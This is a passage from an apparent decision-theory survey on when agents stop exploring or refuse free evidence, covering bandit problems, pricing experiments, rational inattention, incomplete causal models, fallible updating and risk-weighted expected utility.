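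The cut-off rule extends to several untried prices, as long as evidence about one has no bearing on the others. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the solution to John Gittins, who first worked on it with D. M. Jones in the 1970s. Each option gets an index, the safe reward per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that reward for ever and having the chance to try the option. The agent always picks the option with the highest index. At the start, the shopkeeper's high price has an expected profit of 0.25 from the next customer, but its index is about 0.42. The difference reflects what she might learn by charging it. After three refusals, the index is 0.204, barely above the 0.2 she makes at the usual price.

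### Patience

A more patient shopkeeper has more rounds in which to benefit from a discovery, so she explores longer. For a general discount factor δ, the cut-off in the example is 0.2(1 − δ)/(0.5 − 0.35δ).

| Discount factor | Cut-off credence | Refusals before giving up | Chance of abandoning a good price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 0.108 | 4 | 1/16 |
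| 0.99 | 0.013 | 7 | 1/128 |
| 0.999 | 0.0013 | 10 | 1/1,024 |

The chance of error shrinks quickly but stays above zero for every discount factor below 1. Rosenberg and colleagues show why exploration must have some limit. They measure experimentation by the expected reward an agent gives up in each round, compared with choosing the option that then looks best for that round alone. The shopkeeper with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up nothing on her first try, about 0.03 on her second, 0.1 on her third and 0.14 on her fourth. When each amount is weighted by the chance that she reaches that try, the total is about 0.17.

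They prove that, for any optimal policy, the expected total sacrifice is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the gap between the best and worst rewards, averaged over the agent's initial credences. In the example the limit is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, far more than the shopkeeper sacrifices. They also construct problems in which an optimal agent comes arbitrarily close to the limit. The proof relies on the agent's option to ignore further evidence and stay with whatever looks best now. Exploring has to offer her at least as much as that option does. Each sacrifice must therefore raise the reward she can expect in the future, and since rewards have a ceiling, she cannot keep making sizeable sacrifices forever.

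A gambler who discounts the future, and whose levers all pay at different average rates, will therefore eventually pull only one of them. If she kept pulling two forever, she would learn both rates and then keep pulling a lever she knew to be worse. Brezzi and Lai (2000) proved this in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* for levers whose rates are independent of one another, and Rosenberg and colleagues later removed that restriction. *Endogenous* data depend on the agent's own choices, as the shopkeeper's evidence depends on the price she sets.

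Kelly's *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (1981) considers levers that either pay a fixed prize or pay nothing, and that the gambler regards as alike at the start. As the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal policy approaches the "least failures" rule, which is to pull whichever lever has failed the fewest times so far. Every lever that sometimes fails will eventually have more failures than the others, so the gambler keeps coming back to all of them and learns how often each one pays.

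She also never stops using the worse levers. If one lever pays nine times in ten and the other half the time, the worse one fails five times as often, so to keep their failures level she gives it about one pull in six forever. An agent who cares only about her average reward over an unlimited future can instead explore more and more rarely. If the shopkeeper tried the high price only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on until somebody bought, she would be certain to discover whether it was a good price. If it was bad, the failed trials would not affect her long-run average. Complete learning is then compatible with the best possible average, though she still loses some sales.

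Even with discounting, an agent may lose very little reward by making sure she learns the truth. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, show that an agent can always get as close as she likes to the best possible reward with a policy that also teaches her whatever her actions could in principle reveal. The shopkeeper could give up after four refusals but try the high price again every fiftieth round. Discounted to the start, all those later trials together would cost her at most about 0.001, and she would almost surely discover a good price eventually. She has no practical reason to do this, because the discovery would usually come too late to be worth much to her. But if she also cared a little about knowing the truth for its own sake, that would be reason enough to keep testing.

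### Prices that reveal nothing

Rothschild's seller could go wrong by dropping one of the prices on her short list too early. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a myopic seller stops learning even though she can adjust her price by any amount. She knows that one of two demand curves is correct. She has no costs, so her expected profit per customer is the price times the chance of a sale. If demand is steep, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p, and the best price is about 0.78. If it is flat, the probability is 0.8 − 0.3p, and the best price is about 1.33.

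At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is 0.5 on either curve, so neither a sale nor a refusal gives her reason to change her credences. Suppose her credence in flat demand is 2/3. Her expected profit at price p is p(1 − 0.5p), which is highest at p = 1. So she charges 1, learns nothing about which curve is correct, and keeps charging 1 forever. She makes an average of 0.5 per customer, but at the best price she could make 0.544 if demand is steep or 0.533 if it is flat.

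She can also end up at 2/3 after starting with a different credence. As her credence approaches 2/3, her price approaches 1 and her evidence becomes weaker. Harrison and colleagues prove that, when both demand curves are straight lines, a myopic seller's credence can never cross 2/3. If she starts at 1/2 and demand is flat, her credence is certain to converge to 2/3, so she never learns the truth. If demand is steep instead, she learns the truth half the time and otherwise gets stuck at 2/3.

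This doesn't happen with every pair of demand curves. In another of their examples, with curved demand, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's credence passes 0.54. The jump skips 0.95, the only uninformative price, so she learns the truth quickly without trying to. A seller who never experiments therefore learns only if the prices she would charge anyway are informative.

A myopic seller can keep learning at little cost to her profit. Harrison and colleagues have her charge a test price whenever her credence comes too close to the point at which she would stop learning. In simulations of the straight-line example, the best version of this policy loses the profit from about four customers over 2,000 sales attempts, compared with a seller who knows the demand curve from the start. Without test prices, she loses the profit from about 27 customers in the first 500 attempts, and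 the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers.

Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, find the same weakness in the common practice of estimating demand from past sales and then charging whatever price looks best. If the seller's prices vary too little, her estimates will not converge to the truth, however much data she collects. They note that banks often keep the interest rate on a consumer loan fixed for long periods. Such a bank knows well how customers respond to that rate, but may have little idea how they would respond to another. Keskin and Zeevi show that the seller can fix this by deliberately varying her prices. The smallest achievable loss over T periods then grows in proportion to √T, or only to log T if she already knows the expected demand at one price. In either case, the average loss per period falls towards zero.

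A far-sighted seller can get stuck too, as Andrew McLennan showed in 1984, according to Harrison and colleagues. He also used two straight demand curves and a continuous range of prices, and chose the curves so that a seller who maximises her discounted profits has a positive chance of never learning which is correct. Easley and Kiefer's *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) treats a much wider class of problems. Under general conditions an agent's beliefs settle down, though not always on the truth, and whether the best policy leads to complete learning depends on the problem. In 1991, Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien extended Rothschild's finding to fairly general sets of actions.

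When a different person makes each decision, they may all lack a reason to explore. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews and choose between two products. Each buys only once, so she gains nothing from what her purchase would teach later customers. The paper proves that the chance of nearly everyone buying the worse product does not shrink to zero, however many customers come. This remains true if customers are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic about products with few reviews. A small proportion of strongly optimistic customers greatly reduces the loss, because they keep trying the product that others have given up on.

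### When attention is the cost

Even when an agent has all the evidence in front of her, taking it in can require time and concentration. Economists, following Christopher Sims, call the choice to leave some of it unread *rational inattention*. They usually measure how much an agent takes in by the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of her uncertainty. Learning the answer to a question with two equally likely answers reduces entropy by one *bit*.

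Suppose that the shopkeeper has a customer's purchase history on her screen. The customer wants either the plain or the deluxe version of a product, with equal probability. Offering the right one earns 1, and offering the wrong one earns nothing. If she studies the history closely enough she will know which to offer, but attention costs her 1/3 per bit. If she reads just enough to be right with probability q, her expected profit after paying for her attention is

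q − (1/3) × [1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)].

Her net profit is highest, at about 0.72, when the odds that she is right are 2³ = 8 to 1, so that q = 8/9. If she read everything, she would always be right but would make only 0.67, and if she read nothing, she would make 0.5. She therefore does best by reading only part of the history, even though she then makes the wrong offer to one customer in nine.

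As with the high price, beyond a certain credence she should not read the histories at all. If nine customers in ten wanted the deluxe version, she would already be more confident than her reading would have made her, so she should offer it to everyone without reading the histories. The trade-off is the same as in the bandit problem, except that getting information takes effort instead of losing her sales. Entropy is only one way to measure that effort, and other measures give different answers. A critic can also object that almost any ignorance looks rational if one assumes that attention takes enough effort, so the explanation is most useful where there is independent evidence of how much effort it takes.

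### When the truth is not on the list

The shopkeeper may give up on the true hypothesis too early, but she considered it from the start. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents who may not have considered it at all. The agent has credences over *causal models*, sets of equations describing how each variable depends on others. She chooses an action for its immediate payoff and for what she expects to learn, observes some of the results and updates her credences. If she sees something she had considered impossible, ordinary conditionalization gives her no new credences, because it would require dividing by zero. The paper therefore also specifies which models she would turn to after such a surprise.

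They define a *steady state* as a combination of beliefs and an action in which the action is best given the beliefs, and its results give the agent no reason to change them. They prove that if outcomes don't depend on chance and the true model is among those she could fall back on, her beliefs and actions will eventually reach a steady state. There are finitely many models, and every change of belief rules out at least one, so her beliefs can change only finitely many times. The argument does not require her final beliefs to be true.

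Their example is an invented tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They expect a payoff of 9 if they perform the ritual and 0 if they don't. Each time they perform it, the sun rises, as their model predicts. Skipping the ritual once would refute the model, but they are certain of it and so see no value in the experiment.

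Halpern and colleagues contrast this with a well-known story about a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras because he expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. He has not considered that people might breed snakes to collect the bounty. The snake population grows, and his payoff is −5. His model cannot explain this result, so he abandons the model and withdraws the bounty.

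The governor and the tribe both begin certain of a false model and take the action it recommends. The governor discovers his mistake only because his action happens to expose it. In both cases, Halpern and colleagues also assume that the agent would adopt the true model after a surprise. Without that assumption, the governor might have blamed the extra snakes on the weather and doubled the bounty.

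An agent could guard against this kind of error by admitting that her list of models may be incomplete. To represent this, Halpern and colleagues add the probability that an action will produce something she cannot explain and the value she expects from having to rethink. Suppose that the tribe has a discount factor of 0.9, so that performing the ritual for ever is worth 90. Its members think that rethinking their view of the world would be worth 100 and that only a missed ritual could lead them to do so. If they miss one and nothing surprises them, they expect to lose a day's payoff and then resume the ritual, for a total value of 81. They believe they have a lot to lose, so a slight doubt is not enough to justify a morning off. They should take one only if they think the probability of a surprise is above 9/19, or about 47 per cent.

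When chance does affect the outcomes, an agent may never settle on one action. In the last example that Halpern and colleagues give, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, left and right. In her first model, right succeeds three times in four and left half the time. In her second, the rates are reversed. Both actions actually succeed half the time, but she has not considered that possibility. If she keeps choosing right, it succeeds about half the time, which fits the second model, so she switches to left. Left also succeeds about half the time, which fits the first model, so she switches back. Halpern and colleagues prove that she keeps switching forever.

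The switching does her no harm, since both actions are equally good. But suppose she also had a safe option that succeeded six times in ten. Whatever her credences in the two models, she would expect at least one of left and right to succeed at least 62.5 per cent of the time, so she would never choose the safe option. She would go on succeeding half the time instead of 60 per cent of the time. No single success or failure is impossible under her models, so she never gets the kind of surprise that made the governor think again. Someone else looking at her record would soon suspect that both models were wrong, but she uses each result only to compare the two models with each other.

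## A bettor who may misread the report: when the learner is fallible

The weather report was worth 0.25 to the bettor in the horse race partly because she was certain she would use it properly. Now suppose she knows that rain favours A and sunshine favours B, but she has muddled the two before and thinks there is a probability q that she will do so again when the report comes. If she does, she will back B after a report of rain and A after a report of sunshine.

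If she reads it correctly, her bet has an expected utility of 0.25, as before. If she reads it backwards, she backs a horse with only a 1/4 chance of winning, for an expected utility of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −1.25. Listening is therefore worth

(1 − q) × 0.25 − q × 1.25 = 0.25 − 1.5q.

When q is above 1/6, this is negative. Keeping her money is worth 0, so she should refuse to listen, even though the report is accurate and free.

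Her careless friend could also reverse the report, but listening to him is never harmful, because she can allow for his mistakes. If he reverses the report with probability q and tells her "rain", her credence in A should be 0.75 − 0.5q, and she will bet on A only if that is above 2/3. When the mistake is her own, she makes it while forming her credence, so she ends up 75 per cent sure of the wrong horse and has no better opinion with which to correct it.

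| Probability that the report gets reversed | Value of listening if a friend reverses it | Value of listening if she reverses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |

### Being certain of one's own rationality

Good's proof covers only a bettor who is certain that she will conditionalize. Neth calls this certainty immodesty and argues that a rational agent should usually lack it. The bettor is predicting how her own mind will work, and a stroke could make the prediction false. Many Bayesians also hold that one should give some credence to every consistent possibility, and failing to conditionalize is one of them. Psychologists have found that people regularly ignore base rates or expect tails after a run of heads, and she has little reason to think herself an exception. An immodest agent would also stay certain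 of her future rationality even after learning that she had just swallowed a drug that makes people reason badly, because conditionalizing cannot raise a credence of zero.

Even if rationality requires conditionalizing, a rational agent may still worry that she will fail to do it. The standard arguments for the rule are arguments that she *should* conditionalize, or should plan to, not that she will. Neth compares her to a runner who plans to finish a ten-kilometre race but admits that she may not reach the end. An agent can even be sure that she will respond rationally and still doubt that she will conditionalize, if she is unsure that the rule is correct. The philosopher Igor Douven, for instance, has argued that a rival rule leads to the truth faster in some circumstances.

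### Refusing a medical test

Most people who misuse evidence make too much of it rather than read it backwards. In one of Neth's examples, Ann will see one toss of a coin of unknown bias and can then bet on the next toss. If the first toss lands heads, her credence in heads on the second should be 2/3. A cautious bet on heads, which wins $1 or loses $1, would then have an expected value of $1/3. A reckless bet on heads, which wins $2 or loses $10, would have an expected value of −$2. Without seeing a toss, she can do no better than an expected value of $0.

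Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact, become slightly more than 90 per cent sure of a second head (at exactly 90 per cent the two bets tie) and take the reckless bet. Seeing the toss is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. In that case Ann should refuse to see the toss, even though the evidence would be useful to a bettor who responded to it properly.

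Neth uses the same reasoning to explain why people turn down medical tests. Researchers usually cite mistrust of doctors or fear of bad news. He adds that patients may expect themselves, or their doctors, to draw conclusions from the result that they would not endorse now. For example, a blood marker might have risen since the last test but still be within the normal range. The patient mistakes random variation for a worrying trend and asks for more tests that she does not need.

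Suppose a patient has a 2 per cent chance of an illness, and a positive test should raise it to 10 per cent. The treatment is so unpleasant that it is worth having only if the chance is above 30 per cent. If she responds properly, she will decline treatment whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to her. The test can only do harm if a positive result might frighten her into thinking she is probably ill and accepting the treatment.

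The explanation extends to teachers who mark essays without knowing the students' names, investors who avoid checking their shares daily because they would trade on small movements, and people who will not listen to a manipulator even when everything he says is true. Neth concedes that he has no conclusive argument for preferring this explanation to its rivals. A patient who simply dreads bad news would refuse the same test, and we could not tell from her refusal alone which reason she had.

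### A value of information for agents with doubts

To cover such agents, Neth redefines the value of information. Good's formula credits the agent with the best act for each piece of evidence. The new one uses the acts she thinks she will actually choose, and evaluates them by her present credences:

Value of E-evidence = Σ P(E) × [Σ P(she chooses a | E) × EU(a | E)] − max EU(a).

The outer sum runs over everything she might learn, and the inner sum runs over her acts. For the bettor, each report has probability 1/2, and after either one she expects to choose an act worth 0.25 with probability 1 − q and one worth −1.25 with probability q. This again gives 0.25 − 1.5q. If she is certain that she will conditionalize, the formula reduces to Good's.

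Neth proves two further results, assuming that, given the evidence, the bettor's mistakes are independent of which act is best. First, her doubts about her own updating can never make evidence more valuable to her. Second, if she has even the slightest doubt, there is some decision for which free evidence has negative value.

A simple bet is enough to show the second result. Suppose the bettor's only alternative to keeping her money is an even-money bet on B, which the bookmaker will cancel unless it rains. If it rains, B has a 1/4 chance, so she should decline the bet both now and after either report. The report therefore can't improve her decision. But if it is for rain and she reads it backwards, she will accept a bet worth −0.5. Listening is therefore worth −q/4, which is negative for any q above zero.

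When q is small, so is the loss. At q = 0.01 it is a quarter of a cent, and the same doubt takes only 1.5 cents off the report's 25-cent value in the original race. A slightly unreliable agent should therefore still welcome most useful evidence, but she can no longer be sure, before knowing what the decision is, that free evidence isn't a bad bet.

The assumption about her mistakes also matters. If she tended to confuse the horses on exactly the days when the outsider was going to win, her mistakes would make her money. Someone whose hunches were better than her evidence could also do better by departing from conditionalization.

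### Learning without knowing what one has learned

A bettor who conditionalizes perfectly can also lose by looking, if what she might learn does not form a partition. She goes to the stables to find out whether a horse is sound. She thinks three states are equally likely: its legs are bad (state 1), it is sound (state 2), or its lungs are bad (state 3). She is sure that it does not have both faults. The trainer hides faults well, so the horse will look and sound healthy in every state.

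On one view of evidence, she can learn by looking that the legs are good, and by listening that the lungs are good, but in each case only if it is true. In state 1 she learns only that the lungs are good, which leaves "1 or 2". In state 3 she learns only that the legs are good, which leaves "2 or 3". In state 2 she learns both, which leaves "2".

Someone offers her a bet that wins her 1.5 if the horse is sound and loses her 1 if it isn't. Before the inspection, the bet's expected utility is 1/3 × 1.5 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/6, so she declines.

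| State | What she learns | New credence that the horse is sound | Expected utility of the bet by that credence | What the bet pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: bad legs | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 2: sound | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3: bad lungs | 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 0.25 | −1 |

She will accept the bet whatever she learns. She can work this out in advance, and by her present credences she expects to lose 1/6 if she inspects the horse before deciding. She should stay away from the stables, or at least decide before she goes.

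Good's proof requires her present credence to equal the average of her possible later ones, and here it doesn't. Her later credence that the horse is sound will be 1/2, 1 or 1/2, which averages 2/3, but her present credence is 1/3. Everything she might learn raises her credence, which is possible because the things she might learn overlap in state 2. If they formed a partition, some would have to lower her credence if others raised it.

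In state 1 she has failed to learn that the legs are good, and she has no indication that she has failed. State 1 seems to her exactly like state 2, so she cannot reason, "I have learned only that it is 1 or 2, and that happens only in state 1." If she could, the inspection would always reveal the true state and would be worth 0.5.

### Why real evidence might be like this

Whether anyone is ever in this position depends on what counts as evidence. Externalists hold that evidence can include facts about the outside world, such as that a wall is red, as well as facts about how things appear. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that externalists who accept conditionalization must also accept that free evidence is sometimes worth refusing.

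Das starts from the fact that the senses sometimes mislead people without any sign. A white wall under red light looks red. If evidence consists only of truths, someone looking at this wall lacks the evidence that it is red, but she can't tell that she lacks it. The problem remains if an externalist says instead that evidence can be false. Das shows that whenever an agent conditionalizes and thinks she may receive false evidence, there is some decision in which she would do better not to look.

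One undetectable gap in her evidence would not hurt the bettor. If only the horse's legs could be unsound, she would learn that it was sound when it was, and otherwise learn nothing and keep her earlier decision. The loss arises when two sources can each fail undetected and she is sure that they won't fail together. In Das's own example, someone is 99 per cent sure that a wall is red and made of sandalwood. He thinks there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it is white under red light, and a 0.5 per cent chance that it is ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. After he looks and sniffs, his credence that it is red sandalwood will rise to 1 or to about 0.995, whichever possibility is true. Before the inspection he would prefer a guaranteed 0.9925 to a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood, but afterwards he is bound to prefer the bet.

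An opponent could instead hold that evidence concerns only appearances. Das doubts that this helps, because people can also misjudge how things feel. Someone who expects scalding water from a tap may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. He also thinks the view leads to scepticism. A baby seeing a hand for the first time would have evidence only about how it looked, and could be confident that something was there only if she already thought deception unlikely. It is unclear what reason she could have for thinking so before any experience.

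Ahmed and Salow build a betting problem from Williamson's example of an unmarked clock whose single hand has sixty possible positions. A person who glances at the clock can reliably place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes 2/3 confident that the position is even, when it is odd. If the position is even, she becomes 2/3 confident that it is odd. For 60 cents she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking she buys neither, but if she looks she is certain to buy the losing ticket. She therefore loses money every time she looks, whereas the bettor in the stable example loses only on average.

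This depends on how she spreads her confidence. If a glance left her 80 per cent sure of the true position and 10 per cent sure of each neighbour, she would buy the winning ticket. Ahmed and Salow calculate that the example works whenever each neighbour gets more than 25 per cent, if the tickets are suitably priced. They use an ancient story about a dog to answer the worry that nobody can act on beliefs she cannot identify. The dog chases its quarry to a place where three paths meet, sniffs at two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It acts sensibly on its belief that the quarry took the third path, without having any opinion about what it believes.

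Critics of the clock example often reject its margin of error. They hold that anyone who has a piece of evidence can tell that she has it, but the person looking at the clock can't. Das designed his wall example to meet this objection. When his observer has a piece of evidence, he can always tell that he has it. Like the bettor in the stable, he is mistaken only about evidence he lacks.

### Defending the value of evidence

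Kevin Dorst accepts that people can be unsure what their evidence is, but denies that their evidence can have the pattern in the stable. As Das reports, Dorst requires evidence to be *nested*, meaning that for any two things an agent might learn, either they have no possibility in common or one includes the other. The stable violates this requirement because "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" overlap, but neither includes the other. The economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that nesting is enough to restore Good's result if evidence is always true and agents can tell when they have it.

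In the stable example, Dorst's proposal splits state 2 into two versions, 2a and 2b. The bettor learns "1 or 2a" in state 1 and "2b or 3" in state 3. If the two versions are equally likely, her credence that the horse is sound stays at 1/3 in both cases, and she rightly declines the bet. Das finds the split arbitrary. In state 1 the bettor learns only that the lungs are good, and it is hard to see how that could rule out one kind of sound horse and not the other.

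A different defence starts from the oddity of knowing in advance which way one's evidence will point. If the bettor owned the horse and wanted to think it sound, she could visit the stable knowing that the trip would raise her credence whatever the horse's condition. Salow argues in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can deliberately bias an inquiry like this, and that this impossibility strongly supports the principle that people can always tell what their evidence is. Das accepts that such inquiries are possible and gives up the value of evidence instead. Both agree that externalism seems to allow such inquiries, but they disagree about which consequence is harder to believe. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow develops a middle position, on which some people's evidence is hidden from them but no rational person ever suspects that hers is. A rational bettor would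 then never foresee a loss from visiting the stable, so she would never have that reason to stay away.

One can also blame conditionalization. J. D. Gallow has proposed that an agent who updates on some evidence should adopt her old credences given *that she updates on it*, which takes her own reliability into account. Suppose the bettor responds to every sound horse, and to half the unsound ones, as if she had learned that the horse was sound. When she responds this way, Gallow's rule makes her credence that the horse is sound 1/2, and the bet is worth 0.25. This happens two times in three. The rest of the time she knows that the horse is unsound and declines. The inspection is therefore worth 1/6 to her, the same amount it cost her before. Das objects to replacements for conditionalization that hold back an agent's confidence in this way. He thinks that if her evidence entails that the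 horse is sound, she should be certain of it, and that a rule forbidding this whenever she might be deceived would leave her sure of very little about the world.

### Sticking to a plan

The remaining proposals change what the principle requires of the agent and leave evidence and updating as they are. Ahmed and Salow recommend that she make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. She need not learn the answer herself, since she could program a computer to bet according to a fact that only the computer can detect. This can't leave her worse off by her present standards, because her options include doing the same thing whatever the answer. Looking before choosing is good advice when it makes her act depend on the true answer, which it doesn't do in the stable example.

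Ye thinks, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, that this asks too little. Someone who acts at once already makes her act depend on the answer to a question she can answer for certain, such as how a double-headed coin will land, so the advice gives her no reason to wait for better evidence. Ye proposes instead that an agent should prefer more informative evidence to less if she is certain to be *resolute*, meaning she will carry out the plan that looked best before the evidence came in. More informative evidence gives her more plans to choose from, as the weather report did for the bettor, and she is sure to follow the best of them.

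Resoluteness deals with both of the bettor's problems. At the races she can write "rain: A, sunshine: B" on a card and give it to a clerk with her stake, so that he places the bet. The report is then worth 0.25 again, however likely she is to confuse the horses. At the stable she can resolve to decline the bet whatever she sees, so the visit does no harm and may even help. Ye imagines a four-position clock and a person who identifies her own evidence correctly eight times in ten. She loses 40 cents on average if she looks and then trusts her new credences, but gains 20 cents if she plans beforehand to do the opposite of what would be best given those credences.

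Writers disagree about whether a rational person would be resolute. Defenders of resoluteness see an inconsistency in approving a plan and then abandoning it when the expected moment arrives. Their opponents ask why she should act against her present judgement because of what she used to think. Ye takes no side, but notes that the opponents seem to be prevailing in this literature. It is easy to argue that the muddled bettor should stick to her plan, though, because she wrote the card when she was thinking clearly. A plan also has to cover whatever she might learn. A card for two weather reports takes a few seconds to write, but one for every possible result of a medical examination might be impossible for anyone to write.

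### What the learner has to trust

Free evidence is worth having in a given decision only if, by the agent's present credences, the acts it leads her to choose will be better on average than the act she would choose without it. This can hold even if she is fallible, and at the races any chance of misreading the report below 1/6 is low enough. To know in advance that free evidence will not hurt her in *any* decision, she needs much more. It would be enough for her to be certain either that she will learn the true member of a partition and conditionalize on it, or that she will follow the best plan she could have made beforehand.

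Either way, she is relying on a belief about herself, and that belief can be wrong. A bettor who mixes up the horses three times in ten, but is sure that she never does, will listen to the report before every race and lose an average of 20 cents each time.

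## A cautious investor and an unknown coin: risk aversion and imprecise probabilities

The bettors in the last case had reason to refuse evidence because they might misread it, or might not notice what they had failed to learn. An investor with neither problem is certain that she will learn the true member of a partition and conditionalize on it. She may still prefer not to read a free report, because she is more cautious than an expected utility maximizer. Good's theorem does not apply to her, since it also assumes that agents rank their options by expected utility.

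Many people would rather have $5 for certain than toss a coin for $10. Expected utility theory can explain this only by supposing that the second $5 is worth less to them than the first. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory on which someone could value both equally and still rationally take the sure $5, because she gives extra weight to how badly things might go. The theory is called *risk-weighted expected utility*, and Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain how it works. The agent lists an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. She starts with the utility of the worst, then adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her probability of doing at least that well:

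REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ is the utility of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂. The function r describes her attitude to risk, and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p for probabilities between 0 and 1, possible improvements count for less, so the worst outcome matters more. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this attitude risk-avoidant, and their main example is r(p) = p². An agent with this r values the coin toss at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so she takes the $5.

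### A report she would pay not to read

Suppose the investor squares probabilities in this way. A venture will gain her 1 if it succeeds and lose her 1 if it fails, and she is 90 per cent sure it will succeed. Investing scores −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62 and staying out scores 0, so she should invest if she must choose now.

An analyst offers her a free report on the venture. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the report will be bad, which would lower the probability of success to 0.6. Otherwise it will be good and raise the probability to 0.975. After a good report, investing would score −1 + 0.975² × 2, or about 0.90, so she would invest. After a bad one, it would score −1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28, so she would not.

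She can work all this out in advance. If she reads the report, she has a 0.02 chance of losing 1 (after a good report), a 0.2 chance of getting 0 and a 0.78 chance of gaining 1. That scores

−1 + 0.98² × 1 + 0.78² × 1 ≈ 0.569.

This is less than 0.62, so she would rather not read the report and would pay up to 0.051 to avoid it. An expected-utility maximizer with the same credences would value the venture at 0.8 now and at 0.2 after a bad report, so he would invest either way and lose nothing by reading it.

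Good's proof requires an act's value now to equal the average of its values after each thing the agent might learn. For the cautious investor, the average for investing is 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.665, but its score now is 0.62. The two differ because the weight she gives to an outcome depends on the other outcomes in the same gamble. Staying out after a bad report would avoid a loss with probability 0.08 and give up a gain with probability 0.12. By her present scoring, avoiding the loss is worth 0.98² − 0.9² = 0.15, and giving up the gain takes away 0.9² − 0.78² = 0.20. After a bad report, the probability of failure is 40 per cent. Avoiding it is then worth 0.64, and giving up the chance of success takes away only 0.36.

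She would accept some reports. The table keeps the probability of a bad report at 0.2 and varies how bad the news would be.

| Chance of success after a bad report | Chance of success after a good report | Her choice after a bad report | Score if she reads first | Value of reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | stay out | 0.640 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.975 | stay out | 0.569 | −0.051 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | stay out | 0.499 | −0.121 |
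| 0.8 | 0.925 | invest | 0.620 | 0 |

According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Buchak observed that free evidence is harmful to such agents when it is informative enough to change their choice but not too decisive. The reports in the second and third rows fit this description. All four reports are worth nothing to the expected-utility maximizer, so the cautious investor has more reason than the maximizer to read the report in the first row.

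### The Allais lotteries

Choosing a different function r, or a different theory of caution, won't avoid the problem. A puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 shows why. Campbell-Moore and Salow give a version with smaller prizes, in which the agent holds one of a hundred tickets.

| Ticket held | L1 pays | L2 pays | L3 pays | L4 pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
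| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3, because neither is safe and L4 has the bigger prize. No assignment of utilities to money makes both preferences maximise expected utility. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever lottery the agent picks. Under the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which expected utility theory satisfies, such a shared outcome must not affect the agent's preference. The investor who squares probabilities shares the common preferences. If each dollar is a unit of utility, she scores L1 at 1,000 and L2 at about 990, but L3 at 12 and L4 at 20.

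Now suppose that she can find out, before choosing, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4. Each offers $1,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2,000, so whichever she prefers then will conflict with one of her original preferences. If her ticket is not one of the first eleven, her choice makes no difference. So in one of the two problems, finding out will leave her with the lottery she now considers worse. This investor would score ten chances in eleven of $2,000 at about 1,653, so she would choose it over the certain $1,000. In the first problem, finding out therefore amounts to swapping L1 for L2, and she would pay up to $9.90 not to find out.

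The argument does not depend on how she came to have these preferences. Campbell-Moore and Salow credit the economist Peter Wakker with proving a more general result in 1988, that any theory that allows any violation of the Sure-Thing Principle also allows an agent to avoid free evidence. A defender of risk-avoidance therefore cannot solve the problem by adjusting r.

Wakker's result assumes that the agent plans by *sophisticated choice*: she predicts what she will want to do at each later point and considers only plans she would carry out. A resolute agent, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, could read the analyst's report and invest regardless of its findings. Reading would then score 0.62 and do her no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that resolute choice restores the value of evidence, but call this somewhat trivial. In this case, the investor avoids the harm only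 by ignoring the report.

### Could caution still require her to look?

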